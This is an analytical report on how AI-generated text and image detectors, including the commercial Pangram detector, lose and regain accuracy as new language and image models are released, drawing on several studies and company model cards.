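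Yu and colleagues summarise each detector's stability in a single score, 100·μ/(σ + 1), where μ is the average change in AUC from the family's base version to its other versions and σ is the standard deviation of those changes. Since σ is small compared with 1, the score is roughly the average change in AUC, in hundredths. AUC fell on average for 12 of the 14 detectors. Because the score depends only on changes in AUC, a poor detector can rank first. The highest score, +3.9, went to a method based on entropy, or how uncertain a language model is about each next word, but that method's AUC on the fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2 was 0.39, worse than guessing.

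### Vocabulary distance as a warning sign

Nakajima and Mizuno wanted to know why a detector transfers to some model versions and not others. Two people compared 80 rewrites with their originals and noticed that the models changed the text in different ways. GPT-5 used more hyphens than the original in 30 of 40 rewrites, compared with 5 of 40 for Llama 4. Llama 4 used "we" less often than the original in 28 of 40, compared with 7 of 40 for GPT-5.

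To measure such differences across the whole vocabulary, Nakajima and Mizuno calculated how often each word appears in all the rewrites by one version. This gives a distribution P for one version and Q for another. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w)·log₂(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w)·log₂(Q(w)/M(w))

The sums run over every word w. The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. A word that makes up 0.1% of one version's text and never appears in the other's adds 0.0005. A word that makes up 0.3% of one and 0.1% of the other adds about 0.0004. A word that both versions use equally often adds nothing, however common it is.

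For each of the 253 pairs of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on each version, tested it on the other, and compared the average recall of the two detectors with the divergence between the two vocabularies. The rank correlation was −0.85, so detection transferred worse the further apart the vocabularies were. The correlation was −0.92 for pairs from the same vendor and −0.74 for pairs from different vendors, and it was still −0.80 after they controlled for the time between releases, the vendor and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that escaped detection, also had the vocabularies furthest from those of their closest predecessors.

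Nakajima and Mizuno suggest calculating the divergence for each new release as an early warning. I doubt that most operators would gain much from this, because they need a sample of the new model's text to calculate it, and with that sample they can simply run their detector and measure its recall. The divergence would be more useful to someone who pays a commercial detector per text, or who wants to know which older versions a new training set already covers. There is also no established cut-off above which a detector needs retraining, and only two collapses to base one on. The correlation was weaker with the two simpler prompts (−0.66 and −0.73, against −0.81 for the main prompts on the same number of abstracts).

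Individual linguistic features seem to be weaker predictors. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained detectors on text from seven models, four genres and six prompting styles, then correlated the detectors' accuracy on unfamiliar text with shifts in 80 features, such as the frequency of pronouns, past tenses and passive verbs. A few features had correlations above 0.7 in particular set-ups, but none predicted accuracy in all of them.

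### One detector per version, or one for all

Nakajima and Mizuno tested two ways a journal could use samples from all 23 versions. The first is to train a separate detector on each version and flag an abstract if any of the 23 detectors does. The second is to train a single detector on a mixture of the samples.

Together, the 23 detectors caught nearly all the machine-written abstracts, including 98.6% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. However, they also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector adds false alarms. If these false alarms were independent, a human abstract would escape all 23 detectors with probability 0.99²³ = 0.794, and the journal would flag 20.6% of human abstracts. The real figure is lower, about what 12 or 13 independent detectors would produce, because several detectors flag some of the same human abstracts.

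To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each of 23 independent detectors could flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/23), or about 0.044%, of human abstracts, which is roughly one in 2,300. Setting such a threshold accurately takes a lot of human text. Nakajima and Mizuno had 30,925 human abstracts for setting thresholds, so each detector could flag only 13 or 14 of them.

The researchers calibrated the 23 detectors together, which accounts for the overlap between them without anyone having to estimate it. They converted each detector's score into a percentile among that detector's scores on human abstracts, then took the highest of the 23 percentiles as the abstract's overall score. They set one threshold for this score, which 1% of human abstracts exceeded.

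| Approach | Human abstracts flagged | Median recall over 23 versions | Recall on Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each at 1% | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors, calibrated together | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One pooled detector | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

Out of 1,000 human abstracts, the first approach would flag 119, the second 11 and the third 8. The jointly calibrated detectors did at least as well as the pooled one on every version. But they missed one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites, while a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6%. Most of that difference comes from the stricter threshold needed to run 23 detectors together.

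The pooled detector missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites even though it had trained on some, possibly because it had too few examples. Nakajima and Mizuno gave every detector the same amount of training data, so the pooled one received only about 138 rewrites from each version. They therefore trained another set of pooled detectors on all the available rewrites, about 73,000 for the full pool, but this didn't help. These missed 37.9% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites on average, with a range of 10.7% to 74.7% depending on the random split. Of the 230 detectors trained this way, on pools of different sizes, 22 caught fewer than half of the rewrites by a typical version in their own training data.

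A single detector might still cover all 23 versions if it used a larger model with better tuning. RoBERTa-base is small by current standards, and the training settings were the ones Nakajima and Mizuno had used for the small training set.

David's pooled detectors used a larger model, DeBERTa-v3-large, and a second round of training that concentrated on borderline texts, but their results were erratic. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained on the four OpenAI models caught 73% of GPT-4o's text on average, and one trained on the OpenAI and Anthropic models together caught 38%. The apparent drop from adding a second vendor could be mostly chance, because David trained each detector only three times, from different random starting points, and the three runs of the combined detector caught 8%, 16% and 90%. The same combined detectors could catch 90% of the text from any of the eight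 models at an average false positive rate of 0.5% to 0.6%, so their performance depended heavily on the false positive rate allowed.

Pooling across vendors gives little protection against a new model before samples of it exist. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a pooled detector on the 11 versions from all three vendors that preceded GPT-5. It caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, almost the same share as a detector trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions. For Muse-Glimmer, a detector trained on all 22 earlier versions caught 42.5%, compared with 3.8% when trained only on Meta's earlier models. The 22 separate detectors together caught 82%, but they also flagged more than one in ten human abstracts.

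A practical advantage of separate detectors is that an operator can add one for a new generator without retraining the others, which keep what they learned about older generators. The operator still has to recalibrate the whole set, and each addition makes the threshold a little stricter for every detector.

### A commercial detector on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used on its submissions and that PNAS Nexus lists among its screening tools. They submitted 400 rewrites by each of the 23 language model versions and 5,000 human-written abstracts to Pangram 3.3.2, the default in September 2026. Pangram labels each text as fully human-written, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written, which favours Pangram.

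Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 0.11%, far below the 1% that Nakajima and Mizuno allowed their own detectors. Pangram missed about 32% of the rewrites across all 23 versions, ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

Detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models had missed GPT-5 text, but Pangram caught it more often than text from any other version. Pangram had had about a year to collect GPT-5 text before the test, while Muse-Glimmer had been out for only weeks, which probably explains part of the difference between the two. Across all versions, however, release date did not correlate significantly with Pangram's miss rate (ρ = 0.25, p = 0.25).

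Pangram's miss rate also varied by subject. It was lowest for rewritten abstracts from the social sciences (26.5%) and highest for those from the health sciences (45.2%), with physical science (31.4%) and life science (33.4%) in between.

The small detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno built were trained on PNAS abstracts and on rewrites from the same prompts as the test, and they allowed about 50 times as many false alarms as Pangram, so this comparison doesn't show that Pangram is worse. Because Pangram's false positive rate is low, an abstract it flags is very likely to be AI-written. However, an author could avoid detection about four times out of five by choosing one particular free model. These figures are for version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired on September 30, 2026, after the tests.

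### Adding a generator without retraining

Because retraining on every release is expensive, Yu and colleagues propose including the first version of each model family in the training data, in the hope that later versions will resemble it. This raised the AUC of Text Fluoroscopy, a supervised detector, from about 0.81 to 0.86 on later GPT-4 versions, but by only about 0.01 on later GPT-4o versions. Nakajima and Mizuno's frozen detectors are a harsher test of the same idea, since they were trained only on the first version. They worked for Alibaba's models but failed completely for OpenAI's once GPT-5 was released.

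Yu and colleagues replaced the reference model that zero-shot detectors use to calculate word probabilities with a pruned one. This raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUC on text from pruned versions of LLaMA-2 from 0.68 to 0.89. But the new reference model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, was also one of the generators in the test, so the result may show only that a zero-shot detector works better when its reference model closely resembles the generator.

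Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When New Generators Arrive*, take on a harder task than detection, which is to say which generator wrote a text, with "human" as one of the possible answers. A classifier that trains only on a new generator tends to forget the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their method, RidgeFT, limits this without replaying any old texts. It works as follows:

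1. An encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, trains on the initial set of generators. After that it never changes.
2. The method scales down the directions in which texts from the same generator vary most, since these tend to reflect topic and length. It then multiplies the result by a fixed random matrix and sets negative values to zero. After rescaling, each text has become a list z of 4,096 numbers.
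3. For each generator c, the method stores the sum of z·zᵀ over that generator's texts (A_c), the sum of z (q_c) and the number of texts.
4. The classifier's weights come from one formula, W = (Ā + λI)⁻¹B̄. Here Ā is a weighted sum of the A_c, the columns of B̄ are the weighted q_c, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the solution stable. The weighting stops generators with many samples from dominating.

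When a new generator appears, the operator calculates its sums, adds them to the stored ones without changing those, and solves the formula again. This takes a few seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 50 minutes to retrain the whole network on all the texts. The stored data for six sources takes up 782 megabytes, or 46 megabytes after compression.

Sun and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a generator's texts that the classifier identifies with the share of its identifications that are right. They started with five sources (human writers and four models) and added a sixth. RidgeFT had an average F1 of 0.886 over all six and 0.804 on the new source. The best competing average was 0.037 lower, and the best competing score on the new source was 0.107 lower, although several competitors kept old texts.

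RidgeFT would need more work before a journal could use it to screen submissions. It attributed 2% to 5% of human texts to a machine, and Sun and colleagues did not calibrate it to a fixed false positive rate. After another model reworded the AI texts, the share that RidgeFT traced to the right generator fell from 90% to 26%. Training the encoder on some paraphrased texts beforehand raised this to 60%.

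Performance also declines as generators accumulate, because the encoder stays the same. In a longer test, Sun and colleagues began with 6 sources and added 12 more, and the average F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.779. The F1 of an alternative that assigns each text to the generator with the closest average fell to 0.290. In their test with generators in order of release, the newest dated from July 2024, so RidgeFT has not yet been tested on a change as large as GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer. They expect that operators will need to retrain the encoder occasionally.

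### Other genres and lighter editing

Nakajima and Mizuno trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of text from the same journal, an advantage that most detectors in real use lack. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that a change of genre hurt detection more than a change of generator. It tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions on answers from five open models that were not in the training data. A RoBERTa detector still had an AUC of 0.976 to 0.993 on the same set of questions, but a DeBERTa detector had an AUC of only 0.499 to 0.607 on a different set, whichever model had written the answers. The five models were all fairly old, so this is weak evidence that detectors keep working on new generators within a genre, but it is a clear warning against using a detector trained on abstracts to screen student essays.

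The human abstracts also date from 2018 or earlier, and scientists' writing has changed since. A detector that flags 1% of abstracts from 2018 may flag a larger share of those people write without AI today. PNAS abstracts are in polished English, so the study can't show how often the detectors would flag abstracts by less fluent authors.

Besides Anthropic's models, the study leaves out Google's and DeepSeek's, as well as the smaller models that OpenAI sells alongside its main ones.

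Perhaps the most important limit is that all the AI text came from rewriting whole abstracts, whereas many authors only ask a model to correct their grammar or improve a few sentences. The two simpler prompts give some idea of how much harder such cases are to detect. When the detector was trained on text from the exact version under test, median recall was 97.3% for the main prompts, 88.1% for the request to rewrite in academic language and 75.9% for the request to improve clarity. Recall with the clarity prompt fell to 36.6% for one version. These tests used only about 400 training papers, and more data would probably raise all three medians, but the results suggest that even an up-to-date detector will miss a good deal of light editing, whichever model the author used.

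## How a commercial text detector responds to new models

Most journals and platforms buy detection from a company, so they can catch a new model's text only once that company's detector can. Pangram Labs, a startup in Brooklyn, publishes dated announcements of its updates, so they can be compared with the release dates of language models. Besides Substack and NeurIPS, Pangram works with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and the content moderation company Tremau, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Its monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). If Pangram's detector misses a new model's text, all of these customers miss it at the same time.

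### Retraining on false alarms

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they trained the detector. They collected about 28 million human texts from 2021 or earlier, more than half of them reviews, and set 4 million aside to measure false alarms.

Training on more and more of this data soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 texts per genre, and even a million texts did not raise it above 98%. Emi and Spero think the reason is that most texts are easy to classify. A network learns almost nothing from a text that it already gets right, so they needed a way to find the hard ones. Their procedure works as follows:

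1. Train a first detector on 360,000 texts, a mix of human writing and synthetic mirrors.
2. Run the detector over the whole training pool of human texts. Every flag is a false alarm, because people wrote everything in the pool.
3. Pick up to 10,000 false alarms from each genre, about 80,000 in all.
4. Have a language model write a synthetic mirror of each one.
5. Add the false alarms and their mirrors to the training set, and retrain.
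6. Repeat from step 2 until the new detector is no better than the last.

If the detector wrongly flags a person's restaurant review, for example, Emi and Spero ask a language model for a review of the same restaurant with the same star rating and about the same length, then train the detector on both. For some texts they also give the model the opening sentences of the original, which pushes it to imitate the human author's style. They remove phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the model's output because these would make it too easy to detect.

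This approach, called hard negative mining, cut the false positive rate on the held-out texts from an average of 2.29% over ten genres to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles the rate fell from 5.34% to 0.05%, and for scientific papers from 1.54% to 0.04%. Emi and Spero report a fall from 6.60% to zero for emails, a genre they had kept out of training, but elsewhere in their report they give 0.8% for a detector that had not trained on emails.

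Step 2 searches human writing for false alarms, but no step searches AI writing for misses, which are the errors that a new generator causes. Pangram's detector is trained on a new generator's output only when the company adds that generator to the models that write the mirrors. Until then, the company relies on the detector to generalise.

Emi and Spero tested the detector on 1,300 texts from each of seven open-weight models that were absent from its training data. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught between 99.6% and 100% of each model's texts. This was encouraging, but some of the models were probably similar to ones in the training data. Vicuna's developers, for example, had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT.

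### Tests on release day

Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 in April 2025, when Pangram's detector had trained on text from Llama 2 and 3 only. *Does Pangram detect Meta's Llama 4?* (Pangram, 2025) describes a test on the day of the release. Pangram first gave Llama 4 the 11 prompts it had used to test GPT-4.5, including prompts for a school essay, a breakup poem and an escape room review, and the detector flagged all 11 results. Pangram then generated a larger set of texts with its standard evaluation prompts, and the detector caught 7,334 of 7,339 (99.93%).

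Llama 4 seems to have been easy to detect, however. The small detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on text from Meta's earlier models also caught 99.2% of Llama 4's rewrites, so a good result on Llama 4 doesn't show that Pangram's training generalises better than anyone else's.

Pangram has offered two explanations of why its detector should work on new models. Emi, who wrote the Llama 4 post, credits the variety of the prompts and texts in training. *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, July 2026) compares the detector to a map on which similar writers are close together. Aerts argues that new models inherit much of their predecessors' style, so their writing falls in a region that the detector already covers. Nakajima and Mizuno's results support this for most releases, but GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were exceptions, and Pangram had found exceptions of its own by the time Aerts wrote.

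*Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) lists 26 models that generated a sample of held-out texts from Pangram's training sources. Seven have open weights, all of them from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta, and none is a version fine-tuned by someone else. The full training set may include other models.

### The GPT-5.4 episode

Pangram released version 3.2 of its detector on February 27, 2026, according to Thai's *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (2026). GPT-5.4 came out six days later.

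| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Pangram releases version 3.2 |
| March 5 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 |
| March 6 | Pangram reports that its detector catches 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts |
| May 13 | Pangram releases version 3.3 |
| May 15 and 18 | Pangram releases two small fixes, versions 3.3.1 and 3.3.2 |
| July | Pangram releases version 4 |
| September 30 | Pangram retires version 3 |

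*Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026) describes a March 6 test of Pangram's detector on GPT-5.4, a model the detector had not been trained on. The detector flagged GPT-5.4's output for all ten prompts that Pangram had written for GPT-5's release. Masrour then generated 1,141 more texts with Pangram's "synthetic data pipeline", and the detector labelled 1,135 of them fully AI-generated.

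When Ren and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write scientific abstracts, Pangram flagged only 34.0% of them as fully or partly AI-written, although it was nearly perfect on abstracts from older models. Its recall rose greatly after version 3.3.2 came out in May.

On May 13, 69 days after GPT-5.4's release, Pangram (2026) acknowledged in *Meet Pangram 3.3!* that its detector had in recent weeks misclassified some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. The company aimed the update at these errors and reported a threefold improvement over version 3.2 on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7.

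Pangram gave no recall figures, so these ratios are ambiguous. If recall tripled, version 3.2 caught at most a third of GPT-5.5 Pro's texts, since recall can't exceed 100%, and by the same reasoning less than a quarter of Opus 4.7's. If the number of misses fell to a third, version 3.2 might have missed only 3% of the texts and version 3.3 only 1%. The first reading would fit with Ren and colleagues' figure of 34% for GPT-5.4, but the announcement doesn't confirm it.

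Sixty-nine days is also longer than the six weeks or so for which, by Hugging Face's estimate, an open model attracts active interest.

### Why the two GPT-5.4 results differ

Chance can't explain the gap between 99.5% and 34%. With 6 misses in 1,141 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.2% to 1.1%. The counting rules can't explain the gap either. Masrour counted only texts the detector labelled fully AI-generated, while Ren and colleagues also counted those it labelled AI-assisted, which should have given them the higher figure. Both tests probably used version 3.2, which was current when GPT-5.4 came out.

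The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the texts. Ren and colleagues suggest that the length of their abstracts may have mattered, or that their prompt and data differed from those used to train Pangram. Masrour's texts came from the company's pipeline for making synthetic data, so although the generator was new, the prompts were probably similar to those used in training. Ren and colleagues instead used a prompting method from earlier academic work, in which a model rewrites a human abstract and keeps its information.

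The prompt alone was not enough to defeat the detector, since it caught older models' abstracts.

| | Pangram's own prompts | Ren and colleagues' abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | Nearly all caught | Nearly all caught |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% caught | 34.0% caught |

The detector handled a new model or an outsider's prompt alone, but not both together. A plausible explanation is that each change moves a text some distance towards the human side of the boundary, but only the two combined carry most texts across it. If so, a release-day test on the company's usual prompts would overestimate the detector's accuracy for customers whose texts differ most from its training data. Neither test varied length, prompt and subject separately, so it is unclear which mattered most.

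The figures in *Pangram 3.3*, the model card for the update (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), fit this explanation. Version 3.3 missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-written academic texts and 0.23% of creative texts. The highest of the three rates, though still low at 1.50%, came from a random sample of Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put their own questions to language models.

### A release gate for each generator

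A per-generator release gate requires an updated detector to pass a set threshold on each generator separately, so it can catch a weakness that a good average hides. When Pangram later tested version 3.3.2 on about 520,000 texts by 26 generators, the detector missed 1.99% overall but 5.14% of the texts by Google's Gemini models, according to *Pangram 4 review*, a summary of the model card by the software vendor eesel AI. This version would have passed a rule allowing an average miss rate of 2% but failed one allowing 5% for each model family.

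The simplest pass/fail test requires the detector to catch every one of a small number of texts from each generator, such as 60. If the detector's true miss rate on a generator is 5%, the chance that it catches all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Passing therefore supports a miss rate of at most about 5% at 95% confidence. For n texts without a miss, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so the developer needs about 300 texts without a miss to support a limit of 1%.

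Allowing no misses is hard on good detectors, though. One that misses 1% of every generator's texts would fail on any given generator 45% of the time, and it would almost never pass on all 26. A better rule uses more texts and tolerates a few misses:

| Rule for each generator | Miss rate that a pass supports | Chance that a detector with a 1% miss rate passes on one generator | Chance that it passes on all 26 |
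|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in 60 texts | At most about 5% | 55% | Less than one in a million |
| No more than 8 misses in 300 texts | At most about 5% | More than 99% | About 90% |

These guarantees apply only to the kinds of prompt in the test. At the miss rate in Masrour's test (6 in 1,141), a detector would pass the first rule about 73% of the time and the second almost always. A larger sample from the same pipeline would have measured that rate more precisely, but it would not have shown how the detector handles other prompts. With Ren and colleagues' prompt, three abstracts would have had a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss (1 − 0.34³). A useful gate therefore has to test each generator on several genres and several ways of prompting. Testing 26 generators on ten genres with three kinds of prompt makes 780 combinations. At 300 texts each, that is 234,000 texts, less than half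 the number Pangram used to test version 4.

A gate also applies only when the developer ships an update. It could not have stopped GPT-5.4's abstracts from getting past version 3.2, which was already in use. If the developer ran the same test on every important new model, it would at least learn when the current version had stopped working on some kinds of text, and ideally it would tell its customers. Developers could not test all of the 150,000 or so models derived from Qwen, so they would have to choose the most popular ones.

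Pangram has publicly committed to a different kind of release gate. In announcing version 3.3, it promised never to release a detector that catches more AI text by misclassifying more human text. This protects writers from false accusations, but a detector can satisfy the promise and still miss most of what a new model writes. The promise may also slow updates, because it rules out the quickest fix, which is to lower the threshold for flagging a text.

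The promise covers only the overall false positive rate, so the rate could still rise for some kinds of text. In the same announcement, Pangram noted a slight increase in false alarms on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. In the model card for version 3.3, that rate is 0.17% for academic texts, or one text in a sample of 600. Poetry has the highest rate in the card, at 0.49%. A gate for each genre of human writing would catch such increases, just as a gate for each generator catches misses.

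### Tests by outsiders

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) at the University of Chicago tested Pangram, two other commercial detectors and an open-source one. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write a counterpart of each.

Pangram did best by a clear margin. It flagged 0% to 0.75% of human passages, depending on the genre, and missed at most 2% of any model's passages in any genre. It was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing much recall. Running the texts through the humanizer StealthGPT made little difference to its results. The open-source detector, a version of RoBERTa trained on text from the much older GPT-2, flagged 31% to 78% of human passages.

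These results slightly overstate the accuracy of all the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each detector in each genre using the same passages they tested it on. Pangram's thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels, though its results on medium and long passages held up at other thresholds. A more important limit is that all four models had been out for at least three months when the paper appeared, so the study does not show how well the detectors work in the first weeks after a release. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their results to last, and they recommended regular public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

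In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test with newer models and a harder kind of prompt. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT by 99 established authors of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then wrote 297 imitations and 297 plain versions in total. For the imitations, Epoch AI showed a model five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. For the plain versions, it gave the same model a short request on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

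| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram caught all 99 plain passages from each of the three models. By the release gate formula, this supports a miss rate of at most 3% per model for short requests like these. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations, 5% of Claude's and 5% of GPT-5.5's. On scientific writing, it missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations. That sample is too small for a precise rate (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 32% to 65%), but a gate that tested only plain prompts would not have detected the weakness.

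Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict, meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%. It is unclear which rule is fairer, because a teacher might well look into a mixed verdict, while a platform that removes only fully AI-generated posts would leave the text up.

All three detectors missed scientific imitations most often and fiction least often. This matches the GPT-5.4 episode, in which scientific abstracts were also the texts that went undetected. Producing the imitations took only a few examples of the author's writing in the prompt, without a humanizer or access to a model's weights.

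### Pangram 4

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which the company released in July. It reports a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one false alarm in 24,000 human texts, and a miss rate of 0.34%. According to The Decoder, the new detector is six times larger than the old one, and Pangram raised the price of automated access between twofold and tenfold, depending on document length.

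Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.9916, which can't come from the same scores on the same texts as the two error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI-generated texts at a false positive rate of 0.0041% must have an AUC of at least 0.9966, because lowering the threshold never reduces recall. The AUC probably comes from a harder set of texts, so it may be a better guide to difficult cases than the headline error rates.

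Pangram 4's miss rates for individual generators are low and fairly even. eesel AI reports that Grok 4.3 had the highest, at 0.61%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, at 0.13%. The rate for the Gemini family fell from 5.14% to 0.50%. Pangram 4 would meet a strict miss-rate limit for each generator on these texts. But these are Pangram's own measurements, as is the finding that its detector caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts.

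Pangram also found no meaningful link between a model's release date and how often the detector misses its text, and Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant link for version 3.3.2. Each result covers one version of the detector at one moment, after the company had had time to train on many of the models, so neither shows how well the detector catches a model's text on the day of its release.

Outside tests confirm the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 older web pages, which should contain almost no AI text. Pangram 4 caught only 70.8% of AI text in languages other than English, though that was nearly twice the 36.3% that an open-source detector caught.

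Pangram had moved to version 4.1 by early November. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for 4.1 lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that version 4.1 flagged none of the human documents in its test and caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written ones. The 3.3% miss rate is about ten times the rate Pangram had measured for version 4 on its own texts.

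## Image detectors tested on newer generators

Image detectors also struggle with new generators, and social media images can be used to track the decline over several years. Users on X can attach a Community Note to a post they consider misleading, and in many notes they point out that an image is AI-generated. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) used these notes to test frozen detectors on images posted between 2023 and 2025.

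### Images that X users called AI-generated

Platforms have reason to want something faster than notes, because the first note on an AI-generated image typically came 11.7 hours after the post. AI-generated images were also 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as in the collection overall.

Chrysidis and colleagues started with 1.8 million notes on misleading posts, kept those that mention images or videos, and downloaded the posts that were still online. This gave them 66,135 pairs of a note and a post about an image. They then sorted the images into three classes: real images with a misleading caption, edited images and AI-generated images. The sorting worked as follows:

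1. Search the note for phrases such as "AI-generated" or "reused photo".
2. Ask Gemma 3, a Google model that can interpret images, to classify the post from its text, its image and the note.
3. If the two labels disagree, ask Gemma 3 again with the first label as a hint, and take the majority of the three.

The researchers checked 100 images from each class by hand and agreed with the label on 91% of those labeled AI-generated and 92% of those labeled miscaptioned.

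The test set contains all 10,866 images in the AI-generated class from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of miscaptioned images, which serve as the genuine ones. Chrysidis and colleagues matched the two groups by year, with 1,524 of each from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025. Without this matching, a change in the genuine images, such as better phone cameras, could have been mistaken for a change in the detectors' performance.

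Recall fell by roughly 15 to 35 points for all six models, which were tested without retraining. Three are specialised detectors (SPAI, RINE and B-Free). The other three are general-purpose models (Gemma 3, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini), which were asked whether each image was AI-generated or real.

| Model | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 | False positive rate, all years |
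|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 75% | 39% | 31% |
| B-Free | 71% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 | 82% | 62% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61% | 46% | 21% |

The false positive rate stayed roughly flat. If each half-year had as many real images as fake ones, the accuracy figures imply that Gemma 3 flagged about 31% of genuine images at both ends of the period, while RINE went from about 26% to 31%. Lowering the detection threshold to regain the old recall would therefore have caused even more false alarms. By late 2025, RINE flagged 39% of AI-generated images and 31% of genuine ones, so a flag from it was very weak evidence that an image was fake. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate model overall, at 70%, with a false positive rate of 15%.

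Ordinary labelling errors can't explain the decline, although relying on crowd labels is a weakness. If 9% of the "AI-generated" images were real and RINE flagged those at its usual 31% rate, its true recall in late 2025 would be 40% instead of 39%. About four in five of the late 2025 labels would have to be wrong for labelling errors alone to explain RINE's fall.

Other problems with the labels are harder to quantify. The hand check probably tested whether the labels matched the notes, not whether the notes were right. Many contributors cite AI assistants as evidence, most often Grok, so some labels may repeat Grok's own verdicts. Gemma 3 helped assign the labels and was then tested on them, which may explain part of its lead in recall. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the older images, which would exaggerate their decline.

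The set also omits fakes that fooled everyone, because they never received a note. Recall on all AI-generated images is therefore probably lower than these figures, and the gap may be growing as generators improve.

A post's date doesn't show when the generator was released. Fewer than one in ten notes on AI-generated images name any AI model, and some of the models named are assistants that contributors consulted, so it isn't possible to tell from the study how much of the loss came from open-weight generators.

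### Open-source detectors run as downloaded

Tests with known generators fill part of that gap. In a February 2026 benchmark, Ren and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested Pangram) tested 16 open-source image detectors, some in several versions, for a total of 23. The 12 datasets contained images from 291 generators, although not every detector ran on every dataset. The team did not retrain the detectors and used a threshold of 0.5 for all of them.

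The detectors' average accuracy was only 18–30% on three recent generators (Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7), and far higher on older ones.

| Generator | Average accuracy of the detectors |
|---|---|
| ProGAN | 87% |
| StyleGAN2 | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 73% |
| DALL-E 3 | 31% |
| Midjourney v7 | 24% |
| Flux Dev (open weights) | 21% |
| Firefly v4 | 18% |

Each figure covers images from one generator, so it is probably recall, the share of fakes caught. A coin toss would catch half of the fakes but also flag half of the genuine images.

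Average detector accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020–2021 to about 38% on those released in 2024. However, a few detectors were nearly perfect on some recent generators while many others failed almost completely, so an operator who picked the right detector could avoid much of the loss.

Picking the right detector is difficult, however. SAFE was 99.8% accurate on one dataset and 3.2% accurate on another. The median rank correlation between pairs of datasets was 0.52, and some detectors moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking. The detector described in *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) had the highest mean accuracy, 75%, but was only 35–42% accurate on the newest commercial generators.

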